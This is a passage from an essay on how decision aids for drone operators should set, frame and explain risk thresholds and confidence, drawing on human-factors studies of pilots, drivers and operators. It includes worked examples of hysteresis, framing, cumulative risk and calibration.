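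An adaptable setting is useful only if people change it when they should. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann tested one with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers, who could choose between help with analysing information and help with making the decision, but rarely switched. Having the choice could still increase their sense of autonomy, and it did not impair their performance. But an operator who likes having an adjustable risk threshold and seldom changes it will get advice based on their earlier risk tolerance.

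Operators may also fail to change a setting when the risk changes. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with an aid that was sometimes wrong. When participants could choose how much the aid explained its advice, they asked for more explanation on 41% of missions, and more often on those that seemed difficult. The riskiness of the decision did not affect how often they asked, and being able to choose did not help them use the aid more accurately.

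Practice may improve these choices. In an experiment reported in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), people tracked ships with a machine learning aid. The researchers first made them collect plenty of evidence and use the aid often. Once people could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often, but still performed better than they had without it. Operators might similarly learn to use a risk setting by flying simulated missions at several thresholds before choosing their own.

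The case for automatic changes is strongest when the right setting depends on something the aid can observe. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* compared weaker and stronger steering responses in a driving simulator. The stronger response took more effort and led to worse lane-keeping on straight roads, but took less effort and led to better lane-keeping in curves. A car can detect a curve, but an aid cannot observe an operator's risk tolerance in the same way, so it has weaker grounds for changing a risk threshold without asking.

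In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when the automation changed in response to events or signs of the person's state and the system made those changes visible. Visibility matters because, as Vogl notes, earlier research documented people losing track of which mode a complex automated system was in. An operator who does not know that an aid has raised its threshold from 10% to 20% could take its advice to make the pass as a sign that the wind has dropped.

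An aid could combine the two approaches when the operator's choices conflict with the current risk threshold. It could propose a higher threshold and adopt it only if the operator confirms, but lower the threshold automatically and announce the change, since overly cautious advice is easier for the operator to correct. None of these studies tested a risk threshold, so designers would have to check whether operators read the proposal or just press "confirm".

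### Warnings fitted to the driver

Cars that warn of a collision ahead also need a threshold, the distance at which the warning sounds. The warning has to leave room for the driver to react and then brake:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A driver approaching a stationary car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 70 metres to stop, of which 30 are covered before braking starts and 40 during braking. A system could sound the warning at 60 metres for a driver who reacts in 1 second, or at 55 metres for one who still takes 1.5 seconds to react but likes to brake late and hard, at 8 metres per second squared.

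The first adjustment reflects the driver's ability and the second the driver's preference. The difference matters on a wet road where the tyres can provide only the gentler braking. The late braker would cover 30 of the 55 metres before reacting and hit the stationary car at about 44 km/h. A drone's aid could similarly allow for an operator's skill in gusty wind without assuming the aircraft can do whatever a bold operator is willing to try.

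Evidence on warnings adapted to the operator is limited. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors* cites research in which collision warnings helped both aggressive and non-aggressive drivers, but only the aggressive drivers found warnings adapted to their driving style more acceptable. This suggests that bold operators may welcome an aid that adapts to them, but it does not show that such an aid is safer. The paper also cites studies in which drivers with warning systems followed the car ahead more closely, and others in which they kept a larger distance. If a system treated closer following as a sign of greater risk tolerance and delayed its warnings, it could remove the protection that had encouraged the driver to move closer.

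### Aids built on language models

A designer could also set the risk attitude of an aid built on a large language model by describing it in the model's instructions. An instruction to be cautious does not specify a threshold, so the designer would have to find the crash risk at which the advice changes. The designer could present the same pass many times with crash risks from 2% to 30%, in random order and in several wordings. If the instructions set a threshold of 10%, the advice should change close to 10% in every wording.

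The designer should also check that the model gives the same risk estimate whichever attitude to risk its instructions describe. As a simple safeguard, the designer can have an ordinary program compare the estimated risk with the threshold, and can use the language model only to explain the result.

### Preventing advice from flipping

However an aid sets its threshold, its advice can become unstable when the estimated risk is close to that threshold. If the threshold is 10% and gusts move the estimate between 9% and 11%, the aid will alternate between recommending the pass and recommending going home. The choice matters little here, because with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, a pass at 11% is worth only 0.1 less than going home. But an operator who follows every change will use up battery turning round, and one who sees the advice change every few seconds may stop paying attention to it.

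A margin prevents this by setting a different threshold for changing the advice in each direction. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid constantly switching the heating on and off. The aid can also wait until several readings in a row support the change. The table shows both methods applied to nine successive risk estimates, with the aid recommending the pass at the start.

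| Estimated risk | One threshold at 10% | Go home above 12%, pass below 8% | Go home above 10%, pass below 8% | Change after three readings in a row across 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10.4% | Home | Pass | Home | Pass |
| 9.6% | Pass | Pass | Home | Pass |
| 11.2% | Home | Pass | Home | Pass |
| 9.3% | Pass | Pass | Home | Pass |
| 12.5% | Home | Home | Home | Pass |
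| 10.8% | Home | Home | Home | Pass |
| 9.1% | Pass | Home | Home | Pass |
| 7.6% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Changes of advice | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The delay produces the steadiest advice but keeps recommending the pass when the risk reaches 12.5%. Two of the three rules that reduce flipping therefore sometimes recommend a pass above the operator's threshold. The third, which recommends going home above 10% and resuming below 8%, never does, but it rejects some passes that are slightly worthwhile. At 9.1%, for example, going home gives up 0.09, about a tenth of the value of finishing the search. That loss is probably worth accepting for a drone near rock. Whichever rule a designer chooses, the upper threshold must not exceed the authorised risk limit.

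Clare's planner used a different kind of margin. It alerted the operator to a new schedule only if it scored at least 5% better than the current one, although the operator could look for a new schedule at any time. Clare did not compare different margins, so the experiment does not show that 5% is best. A percentage margin also would not work for the gorge, because going home counts as zero and no pass can be 5% better than zero. The aid would need a fixed margin instead. For example, a margin of 0.2 units would shift the risk at which the recommendation changes by 2 percentage points, because each point is worth 0.1 units.

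The right margin also depends on how similar the options are. SCOUT's designers compared two versions of a mission that differed only in where the drones started. When the drones started far apart, the best plan was worth 1,635 points and the tenth best 1,267. When they started close together, the values of the ten best plans varied less than half as much. A small change in R or in a target's deadline could change the ranking of these plans, so the aid should have a reason to replace a plan the operator is already carrying out.

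Adaptive aids have a second source of instability, because the threshold can change even when the risk does not. In the earlier example, after five choices to turn back and two to continue, the aid estimated a 78% probability that the operator's threshold was 20% rather than 10%. If the operator then turns back once, that probability falls to 29%, and if the operator next continues, it returns to 77%. An aid that always used the more probable threshold would reverse its advice after each of these choices.

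The aid could instead raise its threshold only when the probability of the higher threshold passes 90%, and lower it only when that probability falls below 50%. In the same example, the operator would have to continue three times in a row, bringing the probability to 96%, before the aid raised its threshold. Two choices in a row to turn back would then be enough to lower it again. The aid would be slower to raise its threshold than to lower it, but its advice would be too cautious for a few decisions after a real rise in the operator's tolerance.

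A margin or delay should also depend on when the operator can still act. While the drone hovers in open air, waiting for a third reading uses a few seconds of battery. Once it is halfway along the rock, turning back may be as dangerous as finishing the pass. The aid should therefore settle its recommendation before the drone enters the gorge, then change it only if a new hazard makes one way out clearly safer than the other.

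## Framing the recommendation

The way a decision aid frames a recommendation can change an operator's choice, even when the facts are the same. For example, an operator may respond differently to "an 85% chance of bringing the drone back" than to "a 15% chance of losing it".

### Why equivalent descriptions can lead to different choices

The best-known explanation of framing is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to have. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People therefore tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Wiegmann and Goh explain that a pilot who sees turning back as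 a waste of time and money should be more willing to fly on than one who sees it as reaching safety.

The gorge example shows how much the reference point could matter. As before, the operator ends up with 0 units after a crash, 9 after going home and 10 after finishing the search. Suppose the pleasure of a gain grows with the square root of its size, and a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

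| Wording | Reference point it suggests | Value of a crash | Value of going home | Value of finishing | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Going home saves the drone. The pass has an 85% chance of saving it and finishing the search." | Drone lost (0 units) | 0 | 3 | 3.16 | 5% |
| "The pass would finish the search but has a 15% chance of losing the drone." | Drone home, strip unsearched (9 units) | −6 | 0 | 1 | 14% |
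| "Going home means giving up the last strip. The pass has an 85% chance of losing nothing." | Search complete (10 units) | −6.32 | −2 | 0 | 32% |

At a 15% risk, an operator makes the pass under the last reference point and goes home under the other two. The 32% threshold matches that of the operator who saw a finished search as breaking even, but here the aid's wording sets the reference point. The calculation leaves out another part of prospect theory, which is that people overweight or underweight some probabilities.

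A short phrase may not be enough to predict which option an operator will favor. "An 85% chance of bringing the drone back" mentions only the good outcome, so it could make the pass sound attractive. But it could also make the operator think of the drone as something to save, which would favor going home because that saves it for certain. The effect may depend on how the aid describes the other option, so designers need to test the whole display.

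### Experiments with pilots and drivers

O'Hare and Smitheram (1995) applied prospect theory to pilots deciding whether to continue a visual flight into bad weather. According to Wiegmann and Goh, pilots were less likely to continue when the experimenters encouraged them to view continuing in terms of losses and diverting in terms of gains. The experimenters changed how they described both options, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

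The effect did not appear when pilots framed the decision in their own way. This is a problem for an aid that tries to detect an operator's frame and respond to it. If an operator calls turning back a waste of a flight, this evidence gives little reason to expect a riskier choice.

Walmsley (2016), in *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, adds that pilots may naturally come to see diverting as more of a loss as they near their destination, which could help explain why some accept more risk late in a flight. However, this is only a suggestion, and it does not fit well with the finding that pilots' own frames did not have the expected effect.

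Wiegmann and Goh also point out that many studies of this decision gave pilots only static descriptions of imaginary flights. A pilot busy flying may pay less attention to wording, or have less time to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. Wiegmann and Goh left framing out of their own simulator experiment because they wanted to observe pilots' decisions without influencing them.

An aid can also frame its own reliability as a chance of success or a chance of failure. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested this on 30 people, mostly students, in a driving simulator. Before each drive in an automated car, participants saw a message with one of the two framings, for example "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or a relatively low chance of failure. About a minute later, as the car approached a foggy intersection,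 the system suggested braking or going straight on. Participants had seven seconds to follow the suggestion or overrule it.

The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether people followed the suggestion, how quickly they responded or how much they trusted the system. Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 after the success wording and 3.56 after the failure wording. The system's actual reliability mattered much more. People followed every suggestion from a system that was always right, 76% from one that was right three times in four, and 52% from one that was right half the time.

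The study by Li and colleagues is weak evidence that framing would not affect a drone operator. Its messages used phrases instead of percentages, and participants played a word game for most of the time between reading the message and making the decision. The task was also so easy that participants succeeded in 98% of trials. Most importantly, the messages described the system and did not compare a safe option with a risky one, which is the kind of choice prospect theory is meant to explain.

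Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, found that subtle differences in the description of an automated system changed what people expected of it and how much they depended on it. The effect persisted after people had seen some successes and failures, but disappeared as they gained experience and began to rely on what they had seen of the system's errors. A drone operator may not get enough experience to correct for the description in this way, since a single mission contains too few risky passes to show whether a 15% estimate was right.

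### One pass or four

Bracketing refers to whether someone judges risks one at a time or together. An operator who considers only the next pass brackets risks narrowly, and one who considers all the remaining passes brackets them broadly. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven bracketing experiments online with 896 Americans. Their study was a registered replication, so a journal approved the plan before they collected any data.

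One experiment asked people to make two choices:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, as prospect theory predicts. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. How many people chose this better pair depended heavily on the presentation:

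| Presentation | Share who chose the better pair |
|---|---|
| Two separate choices | 5% |
| One choice between the two pairs, without adding up the amounts | 36% |
| One choice between the two pairs, with the amounts added up | 93% |

The 5% excludes people whose two choices did not form either pair. The difference between separate choices and added-up amounts was very large (Cramér's V = 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1). Putting the pairs side by side helped, but adding up the amounts helped much more. If this also applies to drone operators, an aid should calculate the combined risk instead of listing the risk of each pass.

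The experiment most like a series of drone passes did not replicate. Wong and Feldman asked people to imagine five daily bets, each with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. When people decided on all five together, 63% accepted the first bet, compared with 59% when they decided only on the first. A difference that small could easily be chance (V = 0.02). Wong and Feldman suspect that a single online survey made the five days feel unrealistic. Participants also had to work out the combined result themselves, and few people would calculate in their heads that taking all five bets carries only a 19% chance of losing money overall.

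For the drone, the risk of loss grows with each pass. If every pass has the same probability p of a crash, and one pass does not affect the next, the chance of losing the drone at some point in T passes is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

At a 15% risk per pass, four passes carry a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. A display that shows 15% before each pass never shows the cumulative risk. Parmar and Thomas (2020) argue in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* that people cannot reliably estimate cumulative risk unaided, especially when they are busy and conditions are changing.

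An operator can also misjudge cumulative risk by comparing it with a threshold meant for one pass. The table converts thresholds of 10% and 20% per pass into thresholds for longer plans.

| Passes planned | Chance of losing the drone at 15% per pass | Threshold if the operator accepts 10% per pass | Threshold if the operator accepts 20% per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 19% | 36% |
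| 3 | 39% | 27% | 49% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% | 59% |

An operator who accepts up to a 20% risk of losing the drone on each pass should be willing to fly all four passes, although the cumulative risk of 48% sounds alarming. Suppose each strip is worth 2.25 units, the drone is worth 9, and images from completed passes survive a later crash. The plan is then worth about 1.8 units more than going home, and the drone would search an average of 2.7 of the four strips. An aid that displays the cumulative risk should also display how much ground the plan is likely to cover, or it will make long plans look worse than they are.

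The authorised risk limit needs the same care, because it applies to the whole mission. If the limit is 12%, a single pass at 11% falls within it, but four such passes carry a combined risk of 37%. To keep four passes within the limit, the operator would have to keep the risk of each to about 3%.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, but they may share a cause. If the 15% is again an average of 5% in light wind and 25% in strong wind, and the wind stays the same all afternoon, the risk over four passes is 43% instead of 48%. Parmar and Thomas note that storm cells near one another are not independent either, which is one reason they want a computer model to estimate the combined risk.

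After each safe pass, the aid should calculate the total risk from only the passes that remain. If each of four passes carries a 15% risk, the total starts at 48% and falls to 39%, 28% and then 15%. The display should make clear that the total is falling because fewer passes remain, and that the next pass is still as dangerous as the first.

Walmsley describes a 1995 accident in British Columbia that shows the danger of judging each attempt by the last one. Pilots there often flew low in bad weather to "take a look" for the airport, and the pilot of a small airliner had done so successfully many times. According to the accident report, each success makes a pilot more likely to believe that nothing bad will happen. On this flight, the pilot lost track of the situation in poor visibility and the plane hit a mountain, killing the pilot and seven passengers.

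Parmar and Thomas tested an aid that displays cumulative risk as the probability that a route will come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather at least once in the next 45 minutes. People who saw this probability beside a weather radar image judged routes more accurately than people who saw only the image.

In the thesis behind this work, *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, Parmar (2020) analyzed data from 324 students because only 21 pilots completed the experiment. Students did better when they compared two routes than when they judged one alone, which is a reason to show the pass and the flight home side by side. But Parmar compared the cumulative risk figure with no risk figure at all, so the experiment does not show whether a cumulative figure works better than separate figures for each part of a route.

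Parmar also reports that students judged more conservatively as the aid's figure became more accurate. An aid that infers risk tolerance from choices could wrongly infer a fall in tolerance when operators are responding to better information.

### Three ways to word the advice

Suppose an operator's risk threshold has risen from 10% to 20% and the next pass carries a 15% risk. The aid could frame its recommendation to support the operator's current tolerance or to counter it, or it could present both frames together with the cumulative risk.

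| Design | What the aid needs to know | Evidence from operators |
|---|---|---|
| Matched frame | The operator's current risk tolerance and how the wording affects it | No direct test |
| Opposing frame | The same, and whether someone should discourage the change | O'Hare and Smitheram changed pilots' choices with imposed frames, but did not adapt the frames to each pilot |
| Both frames with cumulative risk | The risk of each pass and the number planned | Parmar tested cumulative risk mainly on students, without showing both frames |

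No published experiment seems to have compared these designs on operators whose risk tolerance was changing.

Operators would probably be most comfortable with a frame that matches their current risk tolerance. For a bold operator, the aid could describe going home as giving up the last strip. If prospect theory is right, that wording could make the operator even bolder, which would strengthen the feedback loop between the operator's choices and the aid's threshold.

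An opposing frame could bias the aid's estimate in the other direction. Suppose it makes an operator with a 20% threshold choose as if the threshold were 14%. With the earlier choice formula and k = 40, the chance that the operator makes a pass at 15% falls from 88% to 40%. If the aid doesn't correct for the effect of its own wording, it will estimate that the operator has become more cautious and stop using the opposing frame. The operator will then choose boldly again, and the aid will bring the frame back.

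A designer could correct for this only by measuring how much the wording affects each operator. The aid could also have misread the operator. If the operator's threshold rose because of the whistle from the gorge, an opposing frame would discourage a pass that is worth making.

Showing both frames avoids these problems because the aid does not need to estimate the operator's risk tolerance. With four passes left, the display could read:

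- **Next pass:** 85% chance that the drone returns with the strip searched, 15% chance of losing it.
- **All four passes:** 52% chance that the drone returns with every strip searched, 48% chance of losing it along the way.
- **Going home now:** the drone returns, and four strips remain unsearched.

Operators may still give more weight to one description. In three experiments, Walmsley encouraged 101 pilots to consider additional information before making a judgement. This largely failed to reduce three biases: staying too close to the first information received, looking for evidence that confirms a belief, and judging a decision by its outcome. Walmsley did not test framing, but the results are a reason to doubt that a second description will always cancel the effect of the first.

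The order in which an aid shows the chances of success and failure could matter too. In another of Walmsley's studies, 201 pilots judging the weather relied too heavily on the first information they received. An aid that always shows the chance of success first might therefore encourage the pass slightly. Varying the order would prevent a consistent bias, but it would also make the display slower to read and make an operator more likely to confuse 52% with 48%. A fixed order seems safer for someone flying near rock, provided designers test both orders first.

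Parmar and Thomas cite research on cumulative risk in which people understood the chance that an event would happen at least once better than the chance that it would never happen. The two statements are mathematically equivalent but may not be equally clear, and including both could add a harder number to a display that is already full. The aid should therefore show the full set of figures before the drone enters the gorge.

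### Steering operators through wording

The strongest reason to choose a frame deliberately is that every recommendation needs some wording. If "15% chance of loss" makes an exhausted operator more careful, a designer could reasonably prefer it to a phrase chosen without regard to its effect. The operator can still make the pass, so wording interferes less than software that blocks the pass.

But a hidden frame influences the operator without giving them a reason they can examine. If the wind near the rock has strengthened, the aid can report that, and the operator can check it. An organisation could also use framing for purposes unrelated to the operator's judgement. A service short of drones could emphasise losses, while one under pressure to finish searches could emphasise unsearched ground. A commander who wants less risk can instead set a lower limit openly.

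Wong and Feldman warn researchers not to assume they know which choice is better for someone. They suggest finding out the person's goals, then checking which presentation brings the person closer to them. In their money experiment, one pair of choices was better in both cases, so adding up the amounts corrected a mistake. The last pass at the gorge is different, because operators with thresholds of 10% and 20% can both have good reasons for their choices. A frame that moves one operator towards the other's threshold changes the weight that operator gives to the drone and the search.

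Designers could apply Wong and Feldman's suggestion by asking rested operators to set their own risk thresholds before a simulated mission. They could then test which wording helps the operators keep to those thresholds when tired, and whether they still respond to new information about the search.

Operators could also consent before take-off to being steered. An operator might agree that if their choices become bolder late in the mission, the aid should emphasise what they could lose. This would make the practice more honest, but an operator who changes their mind for a good reason would need a simple way to turn it off. The framing might also lose some of its effect once the operator knows why the aid is using it.

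Steering operators without their consent could damage trust. An operator who reads "85% chance of return" in the morning and "15% chance of loss" in the afternoon may notice the change, begin to distrust the numbers as well as the wording, and then ignore a real warning. Li and colleagues' experiment does not rule this out, because the researchers told participants that each drive used a system from a different supplier. Participants read both kinds of wording and trusted the systems about equally, but nobody saw one system change its wording.

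There may be no perfectly neutral display. Even with both frames on the screen, the designer must choose which comes first, whether continuing or going home looks like the default, and how many passes to include in the total. Both 15% and 48% are accurate, but operators can react to them differently. A reasonable rule is to show the risk of the next pass and the risk of all the passes still planned, in the same format for every operator. The format might still favour one option slightly, but operators and supervisors could inspect it before the mission, and it would not change because the aid had judged someone too bold or too cautious.

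## Stating confidence when risk tolerance changes

Using the same format for every operator does not settle which numbers the aid should put in it. If an aid displays "85% confident" beside a recommendation, the operator could take the percentage in several ways, because the aid could be expressing confidence in any of these:

- the outcome, such as an 85% chance that the drone survives the pass
- its own estimate of that chance, which deserves less trust if a wind sensor has failed or nobody has tested the aid in a gorge
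- its advice, meaning the chance that the recommended action is the better one for this operator

Only confidence in the advice should change with the operator's risk tolerance. Suppose the aid estimates a 15% crash risk, and its estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An operator should go home if the true risk is above their threshold. If the threshold is 10%, there is a 95% chance that the true risk is above it, so the aid can recommend going home with 95% confidence. If the threshold is 20%, the aid can recommend the pass with the same confidence. The last column of the table shows what happens if the wind data are poor and the standard deviation doubles.

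| Operator's threshold | Estimated crash risk | Advice | Confidence in the advice | Confidence with poor wind data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | Go home | 95% | 80% |
| 13% | 15% | Go home | 75% | 63% |
| 15% | 15% | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 17% | 15% | Make the pass | 75% | 63% |
| 20% | 15% | Make the pass | 95% | 80% |

Low confidence in the advice shows when a better measurement would help. If the gain and the loss still add up to 10 units, learning the exact crash risk would be worth about 0.12 units to an operator with a 15% threshold, who might otherwise choose wrongly. It would be worth less than 0.01 units to an operator with a 10% threshold, who would almost certainly go home anyway.

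The aid may also be unsure of the operator's threshold. In the earlier example, the operator turned back five times and then continued twice, and the aid put the probability of a 20% threshold at 78% and that of a 10% threshold at 22%. Its confidence that the pass suits this operator is 0.78 × 95% + 0.22 × 5%, or about 75%. Measuring the wind again would hardly raise that figure, but asking the operator about their threshold could.

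Operators could easily mix up three percentages shown side by side. A clearer display might read: "Crash risk 15%, probably between 9% and 21%. Worth flying only if you accept a risk above 15%." Operators can compare this with whatever risk threshold they hold, even if the aid has estimated that threshold wrongly.

### Why one estimate can serve every operator

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains why calibration matters for decisions. If forecasts are calibrated, a person who has only the forecast to go on maximizes expected utility by acting as if it were correct.

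This result holds whatever the person's utilities are. Operators with 10% and 20% thresholds can therefore both use the same 15% estimate, and so can the operator whose utility is the square root of the units. If the aid raised the estimate to restrain the bolder operator, it would give everyone else who relied on it a wrong figure.

Calibration is not enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. If 15% of all passes end in a crash, an aid that displayed 15% before every pass would be calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell calm air from dangerous gusts.

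### The case for altering the numbers

The argument for altering a probability is that people misinterpret accurate ones. In Parmar and Thomas's weather experiment, the most accurate version of the risk display reduced the squared error of people's probability judgements by 41% compared with no display, but their judgements were still less well calibrated than the display. If an operator sees 15% and acts as if it were 8%, perhaps the aid should show a higher number.

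*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, which American city a photo showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They marked each answer on a sliding scale, closer to either end if they were more confident. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move their own marker. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI system. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

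In the first stage, 49 to 79 people did each task, and after seeing the advice they changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the change in stated confidence that would lead the simulated people to the best final answers. The resulting formula made the advice more confident and set a minimum, so even hesitant advice looked fairly sure, but it never changed which answer the advice favoured.

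In the second stage, 50 new American participants per task received either the original or the altered advice. Accuracy and confidence in the correct answer improved on nearly all the tasks with the altered advice. When British participants repeated two of the tasks, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the altered advice for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant in the combined American and British data.

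So the most accurate number does not always lead to the most accurate decisions. But each of these questions had one right answer for everyone, and the advice was usually more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64%. At the gorge, however, two operators can see the same risk and be right to choose differently, so an aid that pushes both towards one choice will mislead one of them.

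The participants also never learned whether individual pieces of advice were right, and Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed people would keep responding to advice in the same way. They acknowledge that the altered advice can mislead people and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

### Reporting 21% to stop the pass

Suppose the operator's threshold has risen to 20%, the crash risk is 15%, and the designers want the aid to prevent the pass. If the aid reports 21% instead of 15%, the chance that the operator flies falls from 88% to 40%, by the earlier choice formula with k = 40. The aid would have to report 25% to reduce that chance to 12%.

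Whether this helps depends on why the threshold rose, which the aid often cannot determine. The false number also makes a mistake harder to correct than bad advice does. An operator who has heard the whistle from the gorge can reject advice to go home, but has no reason to suspect that the crash risk is wrong.

The false figure also affects other calculations. A 21% risk on each of four passes gives a total risk of 61%, when the true total is 48%. A supervisor might refuse to authorise a plan on that basis, or send a second team that another search needs.

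The operator is unlikely to discover the exaggeration from crashes. The results would favour a 15% risk over a 21% risk by ten to one only after about 200 passes, with around 30 crashes. The operator would much more easily notice that a colleague's screen shows 15% for the same pass, or that the figure jumps whenever they have been flying boldly.

Once the operator knows that the aid has overstated the risk, they take its accurate warnings less seriously. Suppose the operator starts to subtract 6 points from every figure. The wind then strengthens until the true risk is 25%, and the aid reports 25%. The operator treats it as 19% and makes a pass worth 0.5 units less than going home. The aid could report 31% to offset the discount, but the operator may learn to discount that too, and anyone new to the aid would take 31% literally.

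An aid can discourage the pass without changing its crash-risk estimate. It could display "15% crash risk, above the 10% you set before take-off", which is true and gives the operator a specific reason to accept or dispute.

### Prediction sets for cautious users

Another approach keeps the underlying probabilities the same but changes what the aid displays as the operator's risk tolerance changes. The aid can display a prediction set, which is a list of possible outcomes that includes the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An operator who wants to take less risk can ask for a 98% set, which will usually contain more outcomes.

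Kiyani and colleagues study people who care about value at risk, the result they can count on achieving or exceeding with a chosen probability. They prove that well-designed prediction sets contain all the information such a person needs. The person should choose the action whose worst outcome in the set is best.

Their medical example shows how this works. The table gives part of the scoring system they used for decisions based on chest X-rays.

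| Patient's condition | No action | Quarantine | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose an X-ray suggests an 80% chance that the patient is normal and a 20% chance of COVID-19. Doing nothing has the highest average score, at 8, compared with 4.8 for further tests and 3.6 for quarantine. But a 90% prediction set must include both conditions, and the worst score across them is 0 for doing nothing, 2 for quarantine and 4 for further tests, so a cautious doctor orders the tests.

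Kiyani and colleagues compared the two rules on real X-rays. Choosing the highest average score meant taking no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. With sets designed for 98% coverage, their method reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

For the drone, the chosen probability works much like a risk threshold. If the crash risk is 15%, a 90% set must include a crash, so an operator who uses that set should bring the drone home. An 80% set can leave out the crash because the drone has an 85% chance of finishing safely, so an operator who uses that set should make the pass. The aid adapts its display and advice to the operator without misstating a probability.

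But the 80% set would show only "search completed", leaving out a 15% chance of losing the drone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that prediction sets do not quantify risk for people. Value at risk also does not account for how bad the excluded outcomes are, so the 80% set would support the pass whether a crash destroyed a cheap drone or killed someone below. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses part of this problem by studying people who want to limit their expected loss in the worst case consistent with the set's guarantee, so the size of the loss matters.

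The guarantee is also an average over all cases. A 90% set could be right on 90% of flights overall but wrong much more often in gorges, and Kiyani and colleagues say that many uses need guarantees for particular groups of cases. When there are only two outcomes, a drone operator is better off seeing the 15%. Sets would be more useful for a question with many possible answers, such as where the walker might be.

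### Updating confidence during a mission

An aid's confidence in its own estimates can also change during a flight, as sensors fail or the weather moves outside the conditions designers tested. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied the effect of showing pilots these changes. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

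Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is the best evidence for showing confidence, because the pilots were experienced and the study measured whether they kept control of the aircraft.

A more recent experiment found no overall benefit from stating confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. For about half the students, the aid labelled its advice "highly confident", which they had learned meant 90%, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. These labels were accurate. Students who saw them were no better at telling good advice from bad than students who did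 not.

They did use the labels, as these figures calculated from the study's averages show:

| Label on the advice | Advice was correct | Students chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 88% |
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 82% |

Students who saw confidence labels improved greatly on the low-confidence advice, but students without labels did about as well overall. The labels mainly made people more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues report that many pilots in the icing experiment similarly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

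Habitually rejecting low-confidence advice would be a problem with an aid that adapts to risk tolerance. If an operator's threshold rises from 10% to 14%, the aid's confidence in going home falls from 95% to 63%, although the wind has not changed and going home is still the better choice. An operator with this habit would make the pass. The aid should therefore explain why its confidence fell, for example "closer to your limit" or "wind reading out of date".

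The displayed numbers must also vary enough to be informative. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students used an aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. Half of them saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

| Problem | Confidence shown | Advice was correct | Students followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
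| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Showing students the aid's confidence made no detectable difference to how often they followed its advice, how far they stayed from the other ship or how much they trusted the aid. The confidence figures varied by only 15 percentage points while accuracy varied by 41, so they understated how much better the advice was on easy problems. Students also followed the aid less on harder problems whether or not they saw its confidence, perhaps because feedback after each attempt had taught them when it made mistakes.

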